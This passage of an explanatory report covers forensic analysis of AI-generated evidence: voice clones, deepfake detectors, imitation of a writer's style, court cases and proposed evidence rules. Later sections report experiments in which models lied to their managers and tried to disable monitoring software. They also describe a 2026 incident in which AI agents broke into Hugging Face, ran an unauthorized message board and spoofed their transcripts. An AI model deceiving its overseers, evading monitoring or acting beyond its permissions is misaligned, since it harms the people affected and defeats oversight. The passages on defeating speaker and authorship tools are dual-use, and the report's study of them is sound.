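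In their July paper, Fursule and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting thresholds, including one that used the correct answers to the test. The average gap in equal error rates stayed at 1.317 points every time, because no threshold can separate scores that overlap. Setting thresholds by sex also worsened another measure of fairness when the training data were unbalanced.

A likelihood ratio has the same limit. If the system separates a group's voices badly and the expert calibrates properly for that group, the ratios will be accurate but close to 1. An innocent man in that group is no longer at risk from an inflated ratio, but he is also less likely to get a result that clears him.

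Calibrating by group also requires someone to decide which group the unknown speaker belongs to, but the speaker may be faking an accent or have one that fits no category. If the experts on each side can each justify using a different population, the court should hear the likelihood ratio for each.

Better training can narrow the overlap itself. *What You Train Is What You Get* reports an average gap in equal error rates between the sexes of 0.27 points when the developers pooled all the recordings, and 1.04 when they balanced the sexes separately within each kind of fake. For faces, *FYC* (2026) adjusts a finished detector with 10 to 15 hours of further training. The adjusted detectors beat 12 others on 18 of 21 measures. The three on which they lost compare how often a detector flags each group's images, fake or genuine. Those matter least in court, where the question is how often it flags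 genuine images.

A smaller gap can also mean that the tool has become worse for everybody. When Fursule and colleagues trained one speech detector to ignore the speaker's sex, the gap between its equal error rates for men and women shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4. But the rates rose from about 27% to 34% for men and from 28% to 34% for women. TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) describes an extreme case from an international contest that used the AI-Face collection. The top two teams got nearly perfect fairness scores by calling every image fake, which treated all groups equally but wrongly flagged every genuine face. An expert who tells a court that a tool is "fair" should give the error rates for each group along with the gap between them.

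Experts can also decline to report a result when they have no suitable test data, provided they decide this before they see the score. Declining is better than reporting a result based on data from the wrong population. But test data are scarcest for small communities, so innocent people from those communities will most often go without an analysis that might have cleared them.

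## Can the tools be deceived on purpose?

The tools can be deceived on purpose, but how easily depends on the tool and on how much the deceiver knows. In published tests, speaker recognition software has often accepted a cloned voice as the real person's. Language models mostly failed to imitate a particular person's writing, at least when their users made little effort.

The error rates in earlier sections don't measure deliberate deception, because they come from tests in which nobody was trying to cause an error. When an expert says that a system wrongly matches 1% of voices, that figure comes from strangers speaking normally. Someone who wants to frame the former employee has chosen whom to sound like, and can throw away any attempt that sounds wrong. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a speaker verification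 model that accepted the wrong person only 0.01% of the time on ordinary speech. The same model accepted voice clones at high rates from all three cloning systems tested.

### Three aims

A deceiver may want to hide something, imitate a particular person, or discredit a genuine item. Each aim depends on a different error.

| Aim | Error the deceiver needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an author, a speaker or a fake | False negative | A detector passes a faked video of the landlord as genuine |
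| Imitate a named person | False positive against that person | Speaker recognition matches a cloned threat to the former employee |
| Make a genuine item look fake | False positive from a detector | A detector flags the tenant's real video after someone has tampered with it |

If the police use both a speaker recognition system and a deepfake detector, someone who clones a voice needs the first to wrongly match the voice and the second to miss the fake. The court can learn little about either error from a validation study that reports one overall error rate.

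### What a possible clone does to a voice match

Suppose the expert says that the score for the threatening call is 1,000 times as probable if the former employee was speaking as it is if a random stranger was. Such software represents the strangers with a database of other speakers, according to Phonexia's *Interpretation of results*, the documentation for one forensic system. None of those speakers was using a clone of the employee's voice, so the figure doesn't account for the possibility that the call was made with one.

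Let *c* be the chance that the caller used a clone of the employee's voice, supposing that the employee did not make the call. If the clone scores as well as the real man does, the ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [(1 − c) × 1/1,000 + c]

If the chance of a clone is one in ten, the denominator is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the ratio is about 10. The table gives the ratio for other values of *c*, and for a much better system that has a ratio of a million against strangers.

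| Chance of a clone, if the employee didn't call | System with a ratio of 1,000 | System with a ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 909 | about 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |

Better speaker recognition barely helps in the last two rows, because the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ *c*. If the odds that the employee made the call started at 1 to 19, a ratio of 1,000 would raise the probability to about 98%, and a ratio of 10 to about 34%.

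Neither the software nor the expert can supply *c*, which depends on whether anyone had recordings of the employee's voice, a reason to frame him and the means to clone his voice. Even if every defendant now blames a clone, the claim lowers the ratio by less than a tenth when the court puts *c* at 1 in 10,000.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a 2026 review of research on voice and identity, argues that comparing two recordings may show that they share properties of a speaker, but not how those properties got into the disputed recording.

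### Clones and forensic software

The calculation assumes that a clone scores as well as the real person. Two small studies have tested this assumption with forensic software.

For *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?* (2026), Roegner, Werner and Braun recorded one German man on three consecutive days. They made 60 clones of his voice with two cloning programs, using one or two of his recordings, and compared the clones with four other genuine recordings in a commercial forensic system. In 81% of the 300 comparisons, the result correctly supported the conclusion that the voices came from different speakers.

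That average combines two ways of using the software, which gave very different results. When the software compared each clone with one genuine recording at a time, it wrongly accepted the clone in 12 of 240 comparisons. When it combined the four genuine recordings into one sample of the man's voice, it wrongly accepted 45 of the 60 clones, including every clone from one of the programs. An examiner might well combine recordings, because more speech normally gives a better sample of a voice.

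The strength of the result wasn't a reliable sign of error either. In the combined mode, the average likelihood ratio was more extreme for the clones that the software always got wrong than for those it got right half the time. The software could also give opposite answers for two clones made from identical material. The study tested only one man's voice, so it can't provide an error rate for other people, but it shows that an examiner can't assume the software will reject a clone.

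The second study, *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025), tested a system that the forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie use. The system's equal error rate rose from 6% on genuine speech to 20% when the disputed recordings were clones. Both rates are rough because the study had only 24 recordings of 12 public figures. The system also relies on the older i-vector technology. The clones came from public clips labelled as deepfakes, and nobody had tuned them to deceive this system.

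### The ASVspoof contests

Much larger tests exist for research systems. ASVspoof, the contest series whose data trained several of the speech detectors in the previous section, has run since 2015. The organizers distribute genuine and fake speech, and teams return a score for each clip.

Early results from the ASVspoof detection contests were encouraging. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports that more than half of that year's 63 teams beat the two baseline detectors. For the next contest, described in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organizers stopped supplying training data that matched the test, since nobody can predict what real fakes will be like. Results for synthetic speech stayed close to those of earlier editions. But audio detectors that were near-perfect in tests did no better than chance on real-world fakes collected in 2024.

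The fifth edition simulated a more capable deceiver. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain that the people who made the fakes had recordings of each target, and could test and improve their work before the contest using stand-in speaker recognition systems and detectors. Some fakes contained further changes meant to mislead one type of tool or the other. The fakers couldn't test against the contestants' own detectors, so a deceiver with access to the detector used in a case might do better.

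The main test had about 139,000 genuine clips and 542,000 fakes, with 737 speakers and 16 kinds of fake that were absent from the training data. The organizers' speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of about 5% when it had to tell the target from other people, and a much higher rate when the fakes came in. For the detectors, the equal error rates were:

| Detector | Equal error rate |
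|---|---|
| Two baselines, whose designs had done well on earlier contests' data | 29% and 36% |
| Best entry trained only on the contest's data | 8.6% |
| Best entry that could also use outside data | 2.6% |

*ASVspoof 5*, a later article by the organizers (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), reports that the tools performed worse on fakes altered to mislead them and on speech that had been through neural compression.

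The best entry had an equal error rate of 2.6%, but its scores were not calibrated likelihood ratios, which matters more in court than in a contest. The organizers had encouraged calibration without requiring it, and had fixed a threshold in advance for calibrated scores. At that threshold, the winner would have passed every fake as genuine, because its scores were only numbers between 0 and 1. Its Cllr was 0.79, where 1 means the scores give no useful information. The third-placed entry had a slightly worse equal error rate of 3.4%, but a much lower Cllr of 0.19. An expert would serve a court better with the third-placed detector, unless somebody first calibrated the winner's scores.

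These are still research results, based on volunteers' audiobook recordings, which don't resemble a nine-second threat. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that the organizers didn't fully disclose how the fakes were made, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Publishing the missing details would help other laboratories, but also forgers.

### Imitating a writer

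People tried to deceive authorship software long before chatbots. *Adversarial stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) asked people with no training in the subject to hide their own style or imitate someone else's. Hiding reduced the programs' accuracy to about the level of random guessing, and imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. The published texts came from 57 authors. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) obtained similar results but concluded that the original study had overstated the effect of hiding, because the original had no control group. People who write something new for an experiment may become harder to recognize even when they aren't hiding their style.

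Language models could let people with no talent for imitation copy another writer's style. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested this on the emails of 76 people, the text messages of 46 and the tweets of 60. They gave a language model from 2024 samples of each target's writing and had it rewrite another person's text in that style. They then scored the results with six verification methods, some developed by forensic linguists, and converted the scores into likelihood ratios.

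Most of the ratios correctly favored different authors. Detailed instructions to the model worked no better overall than a single sentence. One method gave ratios near 1, which would not help a court decide either way, and two became slightly worse at rejecting the wrong author. Emails were the hardest to reject with confidence, which is a problem because they are so common in disputes like the one over the hospital manager.

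Some methods rejected the imitations more often than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. One method's rate of correct rejections rose by 69% on emails. Zeng and Nini found that the model varied its vocabulary more than the people it was copying, who tended to repeat themselves. They suspect that some methods were partly detecting AI. Detecting AI would protect the nurse if somebody else had used a chatbot to imitate her. But if she had written the letter herself and a chatbot had rewritten it, a method might wrongly exclude her as the author.

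In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models, all available in January 2026. From 2,144 people who had written product reviews, they picked the 100 with the most consistent style. For each reviewer, they gave each model about 2,100 words of that person's writing and had it write about a different type of product, producing 2,400 texts in all. They counted an imitation as successful if a research model of writing style rated its similarity to the reviewer's own texts above a threshold set using pairs of human reviews.

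Three models never succeeded, two succeeded 1.5% and 2.5% of the time, and one succeeded 32.5% of the time. On average, the texts from the five weaker models were about as far from the target's writing as another reviewer's would be, or farther.

Much of the most successful model's result came from copying. Its texts contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same person. An examiner who has the samples could easily find such copying, but the deceiver may have used private messages that the examiner has never seen.

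People with a consistent style were easier to imitate. Authorship analysis presumably also identifies these people most confidently, so the evidence may look strongest against those who are easiest to frame. Gupta and Ishihara chose only consistent writers, so imitation would probably succeed less often with the general public.

Both studies assumed a deceiver who had samples of the target's writing but made little effort and got no feedback from the verification tool. The same was broadly true of *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which tested how well models imitate everyday writers. According to Gupta and Ishihara's review, the models did poorly with blogs and forum posts and better with news and emails. They also note that more strategic attacks on research systems have succeeded up to 78% of the time for imitation and up to 92% for concealment.

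Based on these results, a chatbot user without special skill would probably fail to fool a validated authorship method. But the results don't justify telling a jury that nobody could have faked the nurse's style. Models have improved since January 2026, and Gupta and Ishihara want the tests repeated regularly. A text that doesn't fool software may still fool the person who receives it, and Zeng and Nini did not test human readers.

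### Hiding a voice, or discrediting a genuine recording

A caller who wants to stay unidentified can disguise his voice without imitating anyone. Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023) made controlled recordings of people speaking normally and in disguised or altered voices for *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*. The software generally did very well when people spoke the same way in both recordings. Errors rose in some conditions when they spoke differently, as people usually do in casework recordings. If the caller sounds disguised, a failure to match the employee's normal voice is therefore weaker evidence of his innocence, unless the expert has tested the system on disguised speech.

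There is much less evidence on making genuine recordings look fake. The ASVspoof 5 contest included compressed genuine speech as well as compressed fakes, so its equal error rates cover genuine recordings that had lost quality. The best entry trained only on contest data had an equal error rate of 8.6%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would flag about one genuine clip in twelve as fake. But nobody had altered those clips to trigger a detector, and someone who tried might get a much larger share flagged.

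*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* offers slight reassurance. It reports that a commercial detector passed four genuine clips of one man after they were deliberately degraded in several ways, though the detector became worse at catching clones in some of the degraded recordings. Four clips are far too few to show that the tenant's video is safe from being wrongly flagged as fake, since four correct answers in a row are compatible with a false positive rate of about 50%.

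### Checking for a clone before comparing voices

Both groups that tested forensic software recommend checking whether a recording is synthetic before comparing the voice with a suspect's. The best evidence for this is the second part of ASVspoof 5, where systems had to accept the right speaker and reject both other people and fakes. Wang and colleagues (2024) scored the systems by a weighted sum of the three error rates, scaled so that accepting everybody scores 1.

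A speaker recognition system with no check for fakes had an error score of 0.69. The best competition entry lowered it to 0.08, but adding one of the organizers' own baseline detectors lowered it only to 0.68. A detector is useful only if it can recognize the kind of fake in the case.

The organizers' weights also suit a telephone service better than a court. The organizers assumed that 94% of callers are who they claim to be and 5% are fakes, and they counted accepting a fake as ten times as bad as turning away the right person. The three error rates are more useful to an expert than the combined score, because the clone calculation needs separate rates for accepting other people and accepting fakes.

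Suppose, with made-up figures, that a detector passes 95% of genuine recordings and 20% of clones, and that its errors have nothing to do with the speaker recognition score. The shopkeeper's recording passes. With the one-in-ten chance of a clone used above, the likelihood ratio rises from about 10 to 46:

0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20) ≈ 46

If the clone came from a newer program and the detector passes 70% of such clones, the ratio is only about 13. If the detector flags the recording, the ratio drops to about 0.6, which slightly favors the employee. An expert should therefore include the detector's error rates in the ratio rather than treat the check as a simple pass or fail.

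### Independent methods and original files

A second method helps only if the same forgery would not fool both. For example, a person who recognizes the voice adds little protection against a clone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested how well listeners could tell clones of 220 people's voices from the real ones. Listeners recognized the clones as AI-made about 60% of the time and took them for the real person about 80% of the time, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025).

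A more promising approach uses the court's knowledge of whose voice the recording is supposed to be, which most detectors ignore. An examiner can compare individual speech sounds in the disputed recording with the same sounds in the employee's genuine speech and look for differences that cloning introduces. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) reports that some features phoneticians already use can expose clones, while some broad measures of the whole recording add little. According to research reviewed in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, the differences between real and cloned speech vary between speakers, which is a reason to study the particular person.

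Phoneticians can explain these comparisons to a jury more easily than a neural network's score, but the comparisons still need error rates. *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, a project presented in 2026, has recorded 16 speakers, four from each of four varieties of English, and made voice clones to compare with the recordings. Four speakers per variety could show which features deserve a larger test, but that is too few to show how often an examiner would be wrong.

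An examiner can combine authorship analysis with a search for copied sentences and a test for AI-generated text. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell human reviews from those of the six models. The classifiers named the source correctly about 87% of the time and recognized more than 95% of the human reviews. They did worst on the model that imitated best, often mistaking its reviews for human ones. The tests also used models and a genre that the classifiers had seen in training, whereas an anonymous letter may involve a different model or genre.

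Original files help in a different way, because a person who imitates a voice well may know nothing about the records that a phone keeps. They are especially useful against tampering with a genuine item. If someone alters a copy of the tenant's video so that a detector flags it, her phone may still hold the original. But none of the experiments on cloned speech or imitated writing measured how often such records expose a forger, so courts have no error rate for this check either.

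The original file of the threatening call would not be enough, because it can't rule out a voice clone used during the call, as the *Burnley* case showed. Phone company records could show which number the call came from and whether the employee's own phone was in use at the time, without anyone having to judge the voice.

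## Has fabricated evidence been used against people, and how was it found out?

A cloned voice got a Maryland school principal temporarily removed from his school, two plaintiffs in California tried to win a lawsuit with deepfaked testimony, and federal prosecutors in Texas obtained an indictment of an innocent person based on a false recording. As far as the public record shows, nobody discovered any of these forgeries by running a detector. The Maryland and California forgeries came to light mainly through computer records and a judge's own viewing of the evidence. The published account of the Texas case doesn't explain how the recording was found to be false.

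### The principal's voice

On January 17, 2024, an audio clip began to spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in a private conversation. One Instagram account that carried it had 261,000 followers, according to *Life will never be the same* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). The voice complained about Black students and their test performance, Newsday reports. The private setting made the clip harder to refute, because it explained why no one else had come forward to describe the conversation.

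Many people believed it. Eiswert received threats of violence and was temporarily out of the school, according to GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school*.

He told investigators from the start that he had never said such things and believed the recording was made with AI. The denial alone was weak evidence, but according to WMAR's *Man sentenced for framing school principal with AI, federal trial still pending*, he also suggested that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, was behind it. This gave detectives a lead, and they learned that the two men had talked about Darien's poor work performance, which Fortune (2024) gives as the alleged motive. Police said Darien had searched for AI tools on the school's internet connection and had sent emails about the recording. They arrested him on April 25, fourteen weeks after the clip appeared.

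Detectives asked outside experts about the audio. According to police filings, one found traces of AI-generated content, and Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics professor, concluded that someone had manipulated the recording. These opinions supported Eiswert's account and probably made it easier to bring charges, but they could not show who had done it, while the searches and emails pointed to Darien.

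No court tested the opinions, so the best-known American case of a cloned voice produced no ruling on how reliably an expert can recognize one. In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanor, disturbing school operations, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The Banner explains that a defendant who enters an Alford plea does not admit guilt but accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict. In exchange for the plea, prosecutors dropped the more serious charges, including stalking and retaliating against a witness.

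### Deepfaked testimony in California

Forged evidence did not persuade the judge in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing case in Alameda County. In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. According to the French website DDG, they supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages, which they presented as witness testimony or admissions.

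The judge suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her comparison of three videos that were all supposed to show the same woman. One of them looked like a real person. In the others, besides the flat voice and mismatched lips, she noticed odd word choices and a lack of pauses where a speaker would normally pause, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports. There was also a jarring cut, after which the woman's movements repeated, according to a passage in Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*. (The headline is wrong, because no lawyer submitted anything.)

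The plaintiffs replied, in part, that an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured the evidence. The judge pointed out that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, was not introduced until iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone. The plaintiffs' phone therefore could not account for signs of AI in the video. EDRM, an organization for lawyers and technicians who handle electronic evidence, likens this to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a New York employment case in which the same kind of check worked, although no AI was involved. In that case, a screenshot of incriminating text messages contained an emoji in a design that the plaintiff's old phone could not display.

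On September 9, 2025, Judge Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit with prejudice, which bars the plaintiffs from bringing it again. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-made, and she refused on November 6.

Their objection would have had some merit if she had relied only on her impression of the video, because people in the student experiment described earlier called about a quarter of genuine clips fake. But she also had what appeared to be a genuine recording of the same woman, and an explanation from the plaintiffs that did not fit their own phone. Most deepfake detectors use neither kind of information.

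The video was also crude. *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, a joint article by CivAI and the National Center for State Courts, describes the face in it as nearly motionless and calls the case one of the first in which somebody was caught offering a deepfake as genuine evidence.

### An indictment in Texas

The Texas case did the most serious kind of harm, and the public knows least about it. Its court record is a transcript of the January 21, 2026 sentencing hearing in *United States v. Hernandez*, case 3:25-cr-2384 in the Western District of Texas. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center found the transcript after a judge mentioned the case in their survey on deepfakes, and they summarize it in their memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

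An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss that case without giving a reason on the docket. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The details came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing, where nobody disputed that the evidence was false.

The memo does not name the innocent person, describe what the recording seemed to show or explain what exposed the fabrication. The informant's guilty plea is part of the explanation, but something must have led investigators to suspect the informant first, perhaps an alibi, a second informant or an examination of the file.

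Nobody has publicly shown that the informant used AI. The researchers wrote "false audiovisual evidence", which could also mean a staged scene, a misleadingly cut conversation or a mislabeled genuine recording. A *Forbes* article, reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews as *A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, nonetheless calls it a deepfake in that headline. The article adds that the defense did not have the file when an objection would have mattered, a detail missing from the memo. The consultant Brinsa (2026) is more careful in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, writing that nobody has established the use of generative AI and that nothing public suggests a forensic examination caught the forgery.

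The prosecutors believed the recording, and presumably so did the grand jury that approved the charges. The authentication requirement would not have kept it out at that stage, because most of the Federal Rules of Evidence, including Rule 901, do not apply to grand juries. A grand jury also hears only the government's side, so the accused had no opportunity to deny being there. Even at trial, an informant willing to lie could have satisfied Rule 901 by swearing that the recording was genuine.

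### What a detector could have added

The cases differ in who relied on the forgery and in what ended that reliance:

| Case | Who relied on the false item | What exposed it | Forensic analysis of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikesville | People who heard the clip online | The principal's suspicion, then internet searches and emails | Two expert opinions, never tested at trial |
| *Mendones* | Only the plaintiffs who offered it | The judge's viewing, a genuine-looking video and an implausible explanation | None beyond the judge's own inspection |
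| Texas | Federal prosecutors, who obtained an indictment | Not public | None known |

A good detector could have given Eiswert early support. He spent fourteen weeks with little except his word before the police publicly charged someone. Suppose school officials had at first thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that the clip was fake. A flag from the landlord's imaginary detector, with its likelihood ratio of 18, would have raised that to 2 in 3. That would be a good reason to wait before disciplining him, but weak support for charging anyone with forgery, and it would not distinguish Darien from anyone else at the school.

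A poor detector could have made things worse. The open audio detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did no better than chance on fakes collected that same year. If officials had used one and it had labelled the clip genuine, the result would have been meaningless, but people who already believed the recording would probably have treated it as confirmation.

In *Mendones*, the judge could see without a detector that some of the videos were wrong. A detector might have helped with the other suspicious exhibits, which she lacked the means to analyze. For the message screenshots, though, a court would usually learn more from examining the phone.

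The Texas case shows the limits of these tools most clearly. A deepfake detector looks for signs of synthesis, but the grand jury needed to know whether the events had happened. If the informant staged the scene with real people and a real camera, a perfect detector would have correctly found no synthesis in the recording.

The landlord's detector, which flags 90% of AI-made fakes and 5% of genuine files, illustrates how much that matters. This example assumes that the detector flags staged recordings as rarely as other camera footage, and that the recording was as likely to be false as true before testing.

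| Share of false recordings made with AI | Chance that the detector passes a false recording | Chance that a recording it passes is false |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | about 10% |
| Half | 52.5% | about 36% |
| None | 95% | 50% |

In the last row, running the detector gives the court no information. An expert who reports "no sign of AI" in such a case should add that the scene may still have been staged, and a lawyer should make sure the jury hears both statements.

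These cases are a poor sample of forgeries in general. Each became public because the forgery failed, and two of the forgeries were easy to trace or had obvious visual flaws. The cases show that records outside a file can expose a forgery, but not how often this happens.

### When nobody asked the machine

In Pikesville, police accused a person of choosing a target and using AI to impersonate him. In *Mendones*, people submitted a deepfake to a judge. Investigators could therefore ask the usual questions about who had a motive, who had access and who benefited. The answers would be different if an AI system fabricated evidence, or hid what it had done, without being told to.

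Researchers have produced the second kind of behavior in experiments. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. GPT-4 received an insider tip and sometimes traded on it, although management disapproved of such trades. When it did, it usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to lie.

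Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models a goal and let them find documents showing that their operators' plans conflicted with it. Some models tried to disable the software that monitored them. One of these, OpenAI's o1, kept up the deception in answer to more than 85% of the researchers' follow-up questions.

The researchers had built situations in which deception would help the model reach its goal, so these results don't show how often models deceive in ordinary use. The models are also old. Both experiments involved concealment, and neither went as far as having a model plant evidence against a particular person.

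Concealment can still put the blame on someone innocent. Suppose the nurse lets an AI assistant manage her email, and it sends the anonymous letter about the hospital manager without being asked. The message is in her sent folder, and perhaps the assistant denies having written it. An investigator who used the methods that led police to Darien would find records pointing to the nurse, even though no one had set out to frame her. Her lawyer would need a record, separate from her account, of what the assistant did and what instructions it received, and probably only the company that runs the assistant would have one.

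### What tied actions to AI agents at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what such records look like. While OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using software), some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

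Their evidence came from transcripts of the agents' work and from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Hugging Face's own forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs. The investigators also estimated how much of the activity came from each model, and attributed roughly 5% to one called GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Redwood Research, the safety organization where Greenblatt is chief scientist. Such an estimate depends on the operator having recorded which model ran in each session.

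A court would have to consider that these records can be misleading. Defense One (2026) reports that agents disguised their actions, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An agent's account of its own work is therefore like any other statement by an interested party. It is stronger evidence when it matches a log that the agent could not change, such as one kept by the company under attack.

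OpenAI, which ran the agents, also controlled much of the evidence. Its agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Nearly all their data covered July 7 to 13. OpenAI has since said that its agents began using such boards during training in May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13, as Redwood Research notes. Someone accused of an act on July 20 would need records that this investigation did not analyze.

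### Why writing style can't single out one copy

A linguist can identify who wrote an anonymous letter because each person has fairly stable habits that differ from other people's. It may seem natural to identify an AI agent the same way.

Copies of one model do not differ in this way, because they have the same learned parameters. Two copies with the same instructions and information would produce the same range of texts, with the same probabilities. Suppose someone finds an unsigned message planning an attack and asks which of 700 copies wrote it. The linguist compares it with earlier messages by copy 412. Under identical conditions, any similarity is equally probable whether copy 412 or another copy wrote the message, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds against copy 412 remain at their initial 699 to 1, however long the message is. To reach a 95% probability that copy 412 wrote it,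 the linguist would need a ratio of about 13,000.

Copies in real use will write somewhat differently because their tasks differ. One may have spent hours on a network problem and another on a database, and their messages will reflect it. But if the operator gives copy 412 a new task, its writing may change more in an hour than a person's does in ten years, and a comparison with its old messages could wrongly exclude it as the author. Another copy that takes over the old task may start to write as copy 412 did.

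The content of a message can be better evidence of who wrote it than its style. A message that mentions a file only copy 412 had opened points to copy 412, just as ward slang pointed to the hospital staff. But the agents at Hugging Face shared information on a message board, so a detail one agent discovered could soon appear in the messages of hundreds of others.

Records of which session issued a command identify the copy responsible far better than style does, even when some of the records are false. If 7% of them named the wrong copy and the errors were spread evenly, a record naming copy 412 would be right 93% of the time, while style alone would leave the probability at 1 in 700. The errors probably would not be spread evenly, since an agent that falsified records might do so mostly for the actions it was hiding, so 93% would be too high for the acts a court cares about most.

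Authorship analysis may still help to identify the model, as Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers usually did with product reviews. That could support or weaken a company's claim that its model was not involved. The expert would need samples from the same version of the model, however, and may be unable to get them if the company has withdrawn it.

A court often will not need to know which copy acted, because it is deciding whether a person or company is responsible, and one operator may have run all 700 copies. Writing style does not help show who is responsible either when thousands of customers use the same model. If a threat reads like the work of a popular chatbot, any of its users could have sent it, and the provider's account records are the place to look for the sender.

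## What rules and safeguards have been proposed?

The US federal judiciary has drafted two rules on AI evidence. Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party openly offers as such without an expert, and Rule 901(c) would cover items that the other side calls deepfakes. Neither was in force in early December 2026, and officials seemed close to shelving both. Canada, Louisiana and the European Union have taken other approaches. Practical safeguards such as records of a file's history and money for defense experts would help whether or not the rules change.

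### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Suppose the police in the shopkeeper's case don't use an expert. An officer loads the threatening call and the interview into a speaker recognition program, which produces a page that reads "match". At trial the officer describes running the program and hands over the page. Rule 702 screens expert witnesses' opinions, but the officer hasn't given one. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examining whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can authenticate computer output without a witness, but it shows only that the page came from the program.

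Furman, the federal judge who chairs the evidence committee, describes this gap in its May 2026 report and gives facial recognition as an example. The committee did not want to amend Rule 702 again so soon after 2023, and thought a passage on machines would be out of place in a rule for every kind of expert. In August 2025 the judiciary therefore published a separate Rule 707 for public comment. That version covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, where the same conclusion from a human would be expert testimony. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

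The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings in January 2026. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" covered too much. One submission for the January 29 hearing, in a packet published by U.S. Courts, asked what a simple scientific instrument was, and how anyone could be sure that such a device had not been altered or upgraded. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft:

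| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| How to show reliability | Any proof that satisfies Rule 702 | Ordinarily an expert; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not required | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |
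| Definition of the technology | None | Taken from a 2020 act of Congress |

Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI systems might one day be able to validate themselves. The committee's compromise lets a party rely on tests and studies that show a low error rate. But the committee expects in its draft note that a party will ordinarily be unable to meet the standard without an expert, so the officer with the printout would almost certainly fail.

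The new definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Speaker recognition and deepfake detectors clearly fall within it. A program that counts how often two people write "but" might too, and lawyers could disagree over whether a breath-test machine makes a prediction or takes a measurement.

### What a judge would examine

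The draft note lists points that a judge would usually consider under Rule 707. For the threatening call, they would work out roughly like this:

- Is the training data representative enough to give an accurate result for the population in the case? If the former employee has a rare accent, it should include speakers with that accent.
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, such as nine seconds of phone speech compared with an interview?
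- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can somebody reproduce or audit the result?
- Have organizations independent of the developer evaluated the system, and do they and the opponent have access to it, for example through research licenses?
- Has the opponent received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose?

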